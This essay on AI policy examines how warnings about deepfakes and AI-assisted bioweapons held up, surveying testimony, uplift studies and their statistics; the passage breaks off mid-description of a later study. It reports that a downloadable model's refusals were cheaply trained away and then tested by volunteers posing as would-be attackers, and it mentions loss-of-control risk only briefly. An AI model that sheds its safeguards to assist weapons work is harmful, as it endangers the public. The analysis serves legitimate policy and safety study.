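# What happens to the case for AI regulation when the harms it predicted do not appear

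## How can the case for an AI law depend on a prediction?

AI regulation is the body of laws and official rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Legislators write some of these laws after a harm has happened and others to prevent one. The case for a preventive law depends on a prediction of harm, and such predictions are sometimes wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the European Union as inclined to precaution and the United States as inclined to wait for a known harm or a market failure. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and they report that American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills that year.

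Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering chemistry questions. A frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable now, so any finding about frontier models is about the models of a particular year.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers typically give one group a model and a web browser and another group only the browser, then set both the same task. The comparison matters because much dangerous information is already online, and a model that merely repeats it adds little.

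A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of a real person that was made or altered with AI, such as a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. People also use deepfakes for fraud and harassment, but the best-known prediction was that they would mislead voters.

### Why advocates argued from concrete harms

Many people who want rules for frontier models worry less about forged videos than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In particular, they fear that people will lose control of it. But they have often talked to legislators about nearer dangers. An advocate who uses the pen name Orpheus, then working at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. According to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, Orpheus included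 loss of control in a longer list of dangers but rarely made it the main point.

Part of the reason was a fear of sounding like a film. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats a 2013 remark by the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried that a public raised on Hollywood disaster films might be hard to persuade that real catastrophes could happen. Deliberate misuse by people sounds more sober. In the comments under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus recalled relying on a published catalogue of risks because some of its entries, such as malicious use, felt "less speculative" than rogue AI.

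Concrete harms are also easier to picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives psychological reasons why extinction makes a poor opening argument. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate anything that grows exponentially, so rapid AI improvement sounds unreal to them. They also engage best with what they can connect to their own lives, which is easier with a lost job than with an AI takeover.

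The same researchers tested the idea in October 2025 on 1,063 Americans, who saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. There were 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Picking a message takes much less commitment than writing to a legislator, and the researchers are looking for messages that mobilise people. Weapons of mass destruction drew only modest interest, so public preference can hardly explain why biological weapons were so prominent in the policy debate.

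A likelier explanation is that officials ask for evidence, which is easier to gather about a concrete harm. In an uplift study, researchers can give volunteers a model and measure how far they get with a laboratory task, but nobody can run that experiment on a system that does not exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AGI in their book *AI Snake Oil*: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." It also quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new regulatory ground broken until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems, which is close to asking for an uplift study.

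Advocates may have been more cautious than they needed to be. Orpheus had expected staffers to scoff at extinction but found them open-minded, and would stress loss of control more if he did it again. In Britain, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes briefing lawmakers bluntly for the campaign group ControlAI. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement. One in three of the lawmakers it briefed publicly backed the campaign, including its concern that AI could cause human extinction. These are advocates' reports of their own meetings, with politicians who had agreed to meet them, and signing a statement commits a politician to less than voting for a law. Still, they are evidence against the idea that officials will listen only to talk of near-term harms.

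Some advocates use near-term harms as the first step in an argument about later, catastrophic ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) starts with concrete, small-scale examples of each risk and then describes how they might escalate into catastrophe. This approach grounds the argument in the present, but doubt about an example can lead readers to doubt the catastrophe too.

### The steps from a claim to a lost argument

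The case for an AI law depends on a prediction when an advocate or legislator offers someone's claim about a future harm as the reason for a rule. Later, somebody tests the claim with an experiment, or the predicted date passes. If the claim does not hold up, people also doubt other things the same speakers have said, including claims that nobody has tested.

Opponents can attack any of these steps before anyone has tested it. California's bill SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on the makers of the largest models, was based on predicted harms that had not occurred. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, and his veto message called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. The lack of confirming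 evidence was enough for these objections, although no experiment had refuted the bill's premises.

Critics can also ridicule a forecast before it can be tested, and use it to discredit a whole movement and its laws. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI progress that keeps accelerating, and in one ending AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Although that year has not arrived, a writer in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, calls the forecast "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". The writer then turns directly to the money that AI safety advocates have spent on campaigns and their influence on President Biden's executive order on AI.

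### What the speaker committed to

How much a year without harm should count as evidence depends on what someone predicted beforehand. In a hypothetical example, a hydrologist studies the river beside a town protected by a levee.

A near-term claim is a statement, specific enough for people to check within a few years, that a named harm will happen or has become much easier to cause. Suppose someone says that the river will come over the levee this spring. A dry spring refutes that claim. She would also be making a near-term claim if she said that an ordinary storm is now enough to cause a flood because loggers cleared the forest upstream. Checking that one takes measurements, because a dry spring might only mean that no storm came.

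Suppose she says instead that each spring there is a one in ten chance of a flood. That is a warning, a statement that a harm is possible with some probability, and one quiet year does not refute it. If she is right, the probability of ten dry springs in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so a dry decade would not be surprising. Thirty dry springs in a row would have a probability of about 0.04, so they would be evidence against her warning. The blogger at worldspiritsockpuppet notes that someone who correctly warns of an unlikely event will usually see nothing happen, but argues that this should not excuse an unlimited number of alarms. The blogger proposes keeping long records of people's predictions and scoring them.

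Some warnings give a probability only because something has not yet been measured well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, and their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurement settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more research will not settle whether the war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic loss of control over AI in the same category as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. On that view, research alone could show that a warning about AI was wrong, without waiting to see whether the harm occurs.

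The town council might rely on neither statement and instead require anyone who builds on the low ground to show first that the house will stay dry. The case for this precautionary rule requires only the assumption that floods are possible, not a prediction that one will happen. Its supporters can lose the argument about cost, but a dry spring cannot prove that assumption false. *Regulating AI* (2026) similarly describes the precautionary principle as shifting the burden of proof onto those who promote a technology.

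Casper and his co-writers propose what they call process regulation, which covers how developers work and includes registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They describe these proposals as "risk-agnostic" and argue that thin evidence is a reason to adopt them, since they produce evidence. For substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, they accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that a government needs a stronger justification than usual when it restricts people because of an anticipated harm. Calling a rule "precautionary" therefore doesn't always free it from prediction. A duty to file a report can be justified without a forecast, but a ban on releasing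 a model usually requires some view of how likely the harm is.

### Four findings that look alike

In the town, spring ends with the streets dry or nearly dry, and people say the hydrologist got it wrong. They could mean any of four things.

A predicted harm may fail to appear because the conditions that would cause it never arose. In that case, the claim that the harm would come soon was wrong, but this barely weakens the warning that it could happen. A clean record can also mislead. Casper et al. recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

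Or water may have got into eleven cellars. She was right that the river would do harm, but she overestimated how much. That result still supports a rule about cellar pumps, but not moving the town.

The third possibility involves a study rather than a flood. An engineer compares the river's peak after a dozen storms since the logging with its peak after a dozen similar storms before. The later peaks are 10 centimetres higher on average, but storms vary so much that the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15 centimetres to a rise of 35. Because that range includes zero, the engineer reports no statistically significant effect. This null result does not prove that there is no effect. If the levee has 30 centimetres to spare, the range also includes a rise large enough to cause a flood. Small studies produce null results easily, which matters for the experiments on AI and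 biological weapons.

Finally, a predicted harm may not appear because people believed the warning and prevented it. If a river rises above the old top of a levee but sandbags hold the water back, the town stays dry, just as it would if the river had never risen. A river gauge would show which had happened, but AI policy often has no equivalent measurement. If nobody swings an election with a deepfake, it is hard to know what would have happened without the precautions.

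A false alarm is a warning that no harm followed, whether because of luck, error or sandbags that worked, so both dry springs count as false alarms if she had issued a warning. The term doesn't imply dishonesty. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* would reserve "crying wolf" for someone who announces a danger without believing in it. Only evidence can show whether listeners draw that distinction or simply respond less to the next warning (the cry-wolf effect).

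### Whose credibility is at stake

Suppose the hydrologist was plainly wrong. She has fairly lost some credibility, especially on forecasts she made by the same method. Hydrology has lost credibility only if other hydrologists agreed with her. The case for the building rule may be no weaker, if the council adopted it because of a flood that the town's grandparents remember.

Different AI laws have different justifications, but people confuse them because the speakers, the field and the laws often share the name "AI safety". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic AI rules does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes. By the same reasoning, a wrong forecast about biological weapons is no argument against a law on forged videos. A law can also have evidence behind it before anyone observes a harm.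 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, historical comparison and scientific reasoning as evidence, so a law may still have support after one prediction fails.

A law can also lose credibility before any forecast behind it has been proved right or wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some opponents of SB 1047 were companies protecting their interests, but many of the scholars and others who joined them thought the government was overstepping its authority. The reasons given for the bill did not convince people who had never accepted its unstated premises.

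## Which harms were predicted, by whom and for when?

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. It declined to release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the harmful uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It gave no dates or probabilities for these harms. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. The announcement did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though people often remember OpenAI as having said so.

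OpenAI asked little of governments, suggesting that they monitor the effects and capabilities of AI more systematically and adding in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. Even so, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the next day, described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity.

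OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the version it published in February was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter. In August OpenAI released a version about half the full size and wrote that misuse of it could still change the plan. It released the full model in November 2019. By then researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Because the public had only the smaller versions for those nine months, the lack of strong evidence of misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

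### Biological attacks within two to three years

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, was by 2023 chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate AI. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he classed bias and misinformation as short-term risks and the loss of control over highly autonomous systems as a long-term one. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term, meaning the next two to three years.

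He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply it. Models in 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that models would "fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

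Amodei was warning about what models would be able to do. He did not predict an attack, and he put no number on "substantial". Part of his statement is still checkable, because by July 2026 somebody could test whether a model without safeguards supplied the missing knowledge. Neither a year without an attack nor a test on a model that refuses to answer would settle the question. He did not publish the results behind the claim, although he offered senators a private briefing.

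The claim became less careful as people repeated it. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that Amodei left out the condition about guardrails when he summarised his written statement aloud, though he went on to mention precautions that Anthropic had taken. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already told the witnesses that a number of them "put the timeline at two years", and that it might be shorter. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a news report in the Indiana business newspaper IBJ, said Amodei feared AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A reader who knew only the news report would have had good reason to call the forecast wrong in July 2025, a year before the period in the written statement ended.

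Amodei used the warning to argue for a law requiring every new model to pass safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also wanted stronger security for chips and models, and funding for research on testing. The tests would prioritize biology but could also cover bias, misinformation and a model's ability to escape control. He said long-term risks are hard to address through policy and may be best approached indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Proposals that went well beyond biosecurity therefore depended on the biological claim.

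### Two experiments without a comparison group

Two experiments from the group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to supply the public evidence that Amodei's testimony lacked. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the first, in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour in an MIT class asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and directed the groups to published laboratory methods and to suppliers. Soice and her co-authors concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

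They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise and wrote that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the process of reliably causing a pandemic. None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. The students could use search engines as well as chatbots, and no group was limited to search engines, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

The recommendations were nevertheless specific. Outside experts should test every new model larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before the public could use it. Developers should remove the most dangerous biology papers from their training data. The researchers thought these would be under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of medical and biological research. Every company that makes DNA to order should check its customers' orders.

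In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied models that anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, and outside developers had spent about $200 retraining a version of it to stop refusing requests. Seventeen volunteers, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, pretended to be terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus and questioned both versions for one to three hours.

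The original version nearly always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. No volunteer learned enough to obtain the virus, although one came very close. These results are good evidence that someone can remove a model's safeguards for a small sum. They don't show that a model without safeguards is more useful than a web browser, because this study also had no group with only a browser.

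Gopal and her co-authors claimed that a model makes information easier to find and understand, even if it is available elsewhere, and that this ease affects what people attempt. They wrote that current models had "arguably" not become dangerous enough to justify restricting them, and added, "Future models will," without saying when. They wrote in the abstract that their results "suggest" that releasing the weights of future models will spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, and in the discussion that their findings "demonstrate" this. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to guard them, should be liable for catastrophic damage and should have to insure against it, much as the owners of nuclear power plants do.

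### Governments and elections

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used similar reasoning without making a forecast. It created a category of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was a model that substantially lowered "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In an annotated text of the order from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained the clause about modification by noting that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can cheaply train the refusals away.

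The order also provided for screening DNA orders and for a report to the President on the biological risks of AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to compare the risk with and without AI tools. Neither MIT experiment made that comparison.

The British government was more cautious in *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, published just before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, but to sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It judged that AI could help people gather knowledge about weapons, but that obstacles such as getting materials, equipment and practical skill would remain, even if they were shrinking.

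Warnings about elections were more common and often vaguer. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted to keep voters from seeing political advertisements "that aren't the real people", and Blumenthal said legal limits on some election uses of AI were gaining support in both parties. Neither senator said how many such fakes to expect or whether they would change a result. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when many large countries would hold elections. Their ranking covered all false information, including the kinds that don't require AI.

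| Speaker | Claim | Date or model covered | Stated confidence | Rule it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | People could use the model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | GPT-2; no date | Could "imagine" the uses; unsure of its decision | Its own staged release; government monitoring |
| Amodei, 2023 | Models could supply all the missing knowledge for a large biological attack | Models of 2025–26, if nobody adds safeguards | "Substantial risk" | Compulsory safety tests before release |
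| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbots will make pandemic viruses widely accessible once scientists identify them | Language models in general; no date | Results "suggest" it | Outside tests of models larger than GPT-3; filtered training data; DNA screening |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Releasing weights will spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses | Future, more capable models; no date | "Suggest" in one place, "demonstrate" in another | Liability and compulsory insurance |
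| US executive order, 2023 | Some models may make weapons much easier for non-experts | Any model that fits the definition | None stated | DNA screening; a report on biological risk |
| British government, 2023 | AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones | To 2025 | More likely than not | No particular rule |
| Klobuchar, 2023 | Fake advertisements could mislead voters | Elections; no date | None stated | Rules on fake political advertisements |
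| World Economic Forum, 2024 | False information is the most severe global risk | The next two years | A ranking by surveyed experts | No particular rule |

Only Amodei, the British government and the World Economic Forum gave a period in which their predictions could be checked, and none of them predicted a particular event. The MIT researchers made the two statements worded with the most certainty, but gave no date for either.

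### An audit of the evidence

In the autumn of 2023 the blogger 1a3orn checked how well such claims supported policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had published a paper arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn followed up every citation in the paper that concerned biological risk. On this view, useful evidence must show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacle is equipment or laboratory skill, a well-informed chatbot makes the task only slightly easier.

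None of the citations met these conditions. Some concerned other matters, such as AI systems that plan chemistry experiments. Others led to statements by Anthropic, including Amodei's testimony. 1a3orn counted these as "more than zero evidence", but readers could not examine them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) reported no experiment and claimed only that language models "may lower the barriers" to misuse. The only remaining citation was the MIT classroom exercise, which the Center for AI Safety had also cited in its overview of catastrophic risks. The test with Llama 2, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, had the same flaw as the classroom exercise.

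Neither experiment included a group that had only the internet, so no result could have shown that the models added nothing. This flaw is more serious than a small sample would be. Readers who already expected the models to be dangerous therefore learned almost nothing new about that from the experiments. 1a3orn also noted that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and suspected that it had paid for a conclusion. The evidence for this suspicion is weaker. A commenter at an organisation it funded said they had never known it to request a particular finding, and another pointed to research it had funded that reached the opposite conclusion.

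Defenders of the policy paper replied that it was about future models. A footnote said that the paper did not claim existing models were "already too risky" and made no predictions about the next generation. 1a3orn admitted to having paid too little attention to this distinction, but found the paper inconsistent, because it also called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to cause specific extreme harms, and recommended that governments act soon. One of the paper's authors accepted that the criticism of the biological literature, and of how strongly the paper had put its case, was valid.

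It is consistent to prepare now for a model that does not exist yet. Laws take time to write, and a developer cannot take back weights that others have copied. But the argument for preparing early depends on a forecast of what later models will be able to do, and the 2023 experiments gave that forecast little support.

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded much the same in the comments. The team had considered a control group that used only Google but decided against it. The co-author agreed that without one, it "does not follow from the paper" that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author still defended the claim about future models, and asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different. 1a3orn expected language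 models to speed up laboratory work in general, much as spreadsheets had, and thought that society would probably gain more from this than terrorists would.

A colleague at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the researchers worked, said that people who study biological weapons often hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence must be "above reproach" in the reasoning they make public, and should pay informed critics to examine it. The same demand would apply to Anthropic's private briefings.

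### Proposing a threshold and making a prediction

By the end of 2024, some commentators were accusing AI safety advocates of having cried wolf about catastrophe. Early in 2025, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers share those advocates' worries, looked for the failed predictions. The essayist examined five published accusations, and none cited a failed prediction. The essayist then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the essayist's followers were mostly sympathetic to the cause. It was also early, since the period in Amodei's testimony had at least six months left, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had estimated that AI smarter than people would arrive 5 to 20 years from 2023.

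The essayist did find proposals for regulation that started at very low thresholds. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, defined a class of models that could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were seriously wrong. The class began at models trained with 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, a level already passed by Llama 2, which anyone could download. The essayist called this a mistake that contributed to the impression of crying wolf, but insisted that a proposal to regulate above some level is not a prediction of disaster above it.

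This is true of most safety rules, including the one for building on low ground in the hydrologist's town. But the more a rule costs, the more likely the harm must be to justify it. Suppose that a rule costs *C* for each model, that the feared harm would cost *D*, and that the rule removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If *p* is the probability that a model above the threshold causes the harm when there is no rule, the rule is worth its cost only if

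*p* > *C* / (*r* × *D*).

Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of harm, with probability *p*. A safety audit that costs $10 million and halves the risk is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.02%. Withdrawing the model, if it is worth $10 billion, removes the risk entirely but is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. Now suppose that developers release thirty models above the threshold with no rule in place, and no harm follows. If the chance of harm was 0.02% for each model, the probability of this outcome was more than 99%, so it is no argument against the audits. If the chance was 10% for each, the probability was about 4%, as it was for the hydrologist's thirty dry springs, and anyone who wanted all thirty models withdrawn would need to explain why no harm followed.

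The essayist's distinction therefore defends light duties well but burdensome ones poorly. The Future Society proposed both kinds, asking for outside audits and for developers to withdraw any model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". According to a reply that the essayist could not verify, the protest group StopAI went further and once demanded the deletion of all models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations because they risked causing human extinction. The essayist regarded this as the clearest case of crying wolf and asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

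The essayist also wrote that critics could fairly accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most.

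## What have studies found about AI and biological weapons?

The 2023 experiments had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not measure how much AI helped people beyond what they could do with the internet alone. In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute that often works for the government, each published a study that included such a group.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND put 36 people into teams of three and gave each team up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack with mass casualties. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly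 better. With 12 teams split among three groups, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used ordinary public chatbots, which refused some of their requests, so the study could not show what a model without safeguards would add.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. It used a research version of the model that refused less than the public one, and set written tasks on the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. The biologists gained more than the students, although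 the public warnings had mostly been about people without training.

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and judged that neither chatbots nor specialised AI tools for biology posed an immediate risk. They also considered the existing studies early, often speculative and weak in method, so the evidence for their own conclusion was thin too. Stephen Casper, a co-author, soon afterwards defended some kinds of regulation even when evidence is thin in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

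### Virology tests and the safeguards of 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere, covers practical problems that come up when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Random guessing on a question with ten statements would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties, with the internet but without AI or colleagues, got about 22% right. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

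The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic was running its own uplift trials, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Of seven AI developers, the institute listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 study was eighteen months old by then.

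Anthropic had promised to apply a package of stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution once a stated capability is observed. The protections include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave this much help, and so released it with the ASL-3 safeguards. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

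In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company had shown that an amateur could make a weapon with its model, but both acted because they could not show that their models were safe without the extra protections.

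### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All these studies had people write plans or answer questions. Over the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps people do the hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, the largest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short.

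The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and goals, but did not teach them techniques or give them instructions. Participants had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

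Participants had five tasks. They first learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and make a harmless virus in cells. The fifth was to measure an amount of RNA. Together the tasks resemble the steps a scientist takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used nothing dangerous. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

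The study's main measure, declared in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

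P is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. For the three core tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The cell culture results look more favorable to AI, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. But the gap is significant only among participants who kept attending, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks separately, which raises the chance that one result would look significant by luck.

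Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model gives each participant a skill level and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from a task that many people completed can improve the estimate for one that few did. The researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%.

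This estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers devised the analysis after the fact and assumed that how much the models helped with one task is evidence of how much they helped with another. Their reading of the chat logs gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

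The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. At every step except the final completion of the DNA task, the share who reached it was larger in the AI group. Depending on the task, the researchers put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%. The step counts are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because someone whom AI helped to begin a task may also have reached several later steps as a result. They are still fair evidence that AI helped more novices get started.

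### How large an effect the trial could detect

A null result is informative only about effects that the study could have found. Let *a* be the success rate with the internet alone, *b* the rate with AI, *m* the average of the two, and *n* the number of people in each group. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when

*b* − *a* = 1.645 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*) + 0.842 × √((*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*).

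The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and 0.842 from the target of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *a* at 6.6% and *n* at 77, the equation gives a *b* of about 20%. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small counts but is stricter, and this raises *b* to about 22%. AI therefore had to make novices at least three times as likely to succeed for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

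Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect that gap. But the tasks were much harder than the pilot runs had suggested. Using the actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

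So the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances of success, but it does indicate that those chances were low even with AI. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate, calculated by the method the researchers used for such rates, runs from about 2% to 13%. At the top of that range, about seven in eight beginners like these would still fail to finish a simplified, harmless version of the work in eight weeks, with a free laboratory and unfiltered models.

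### Written tasks with the same generation of models

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. The volunteers used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some, Claude Opus 4, but every task could be done at a computer.

Ten of the volunteers had no scientific background. Over two months they answered difficult biology questions, using AI for some and only the internet for others. Another 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did one long computing task, either with AI or with only the internet. Volunteers could spend up to 13 hours on the most demanding tasks.

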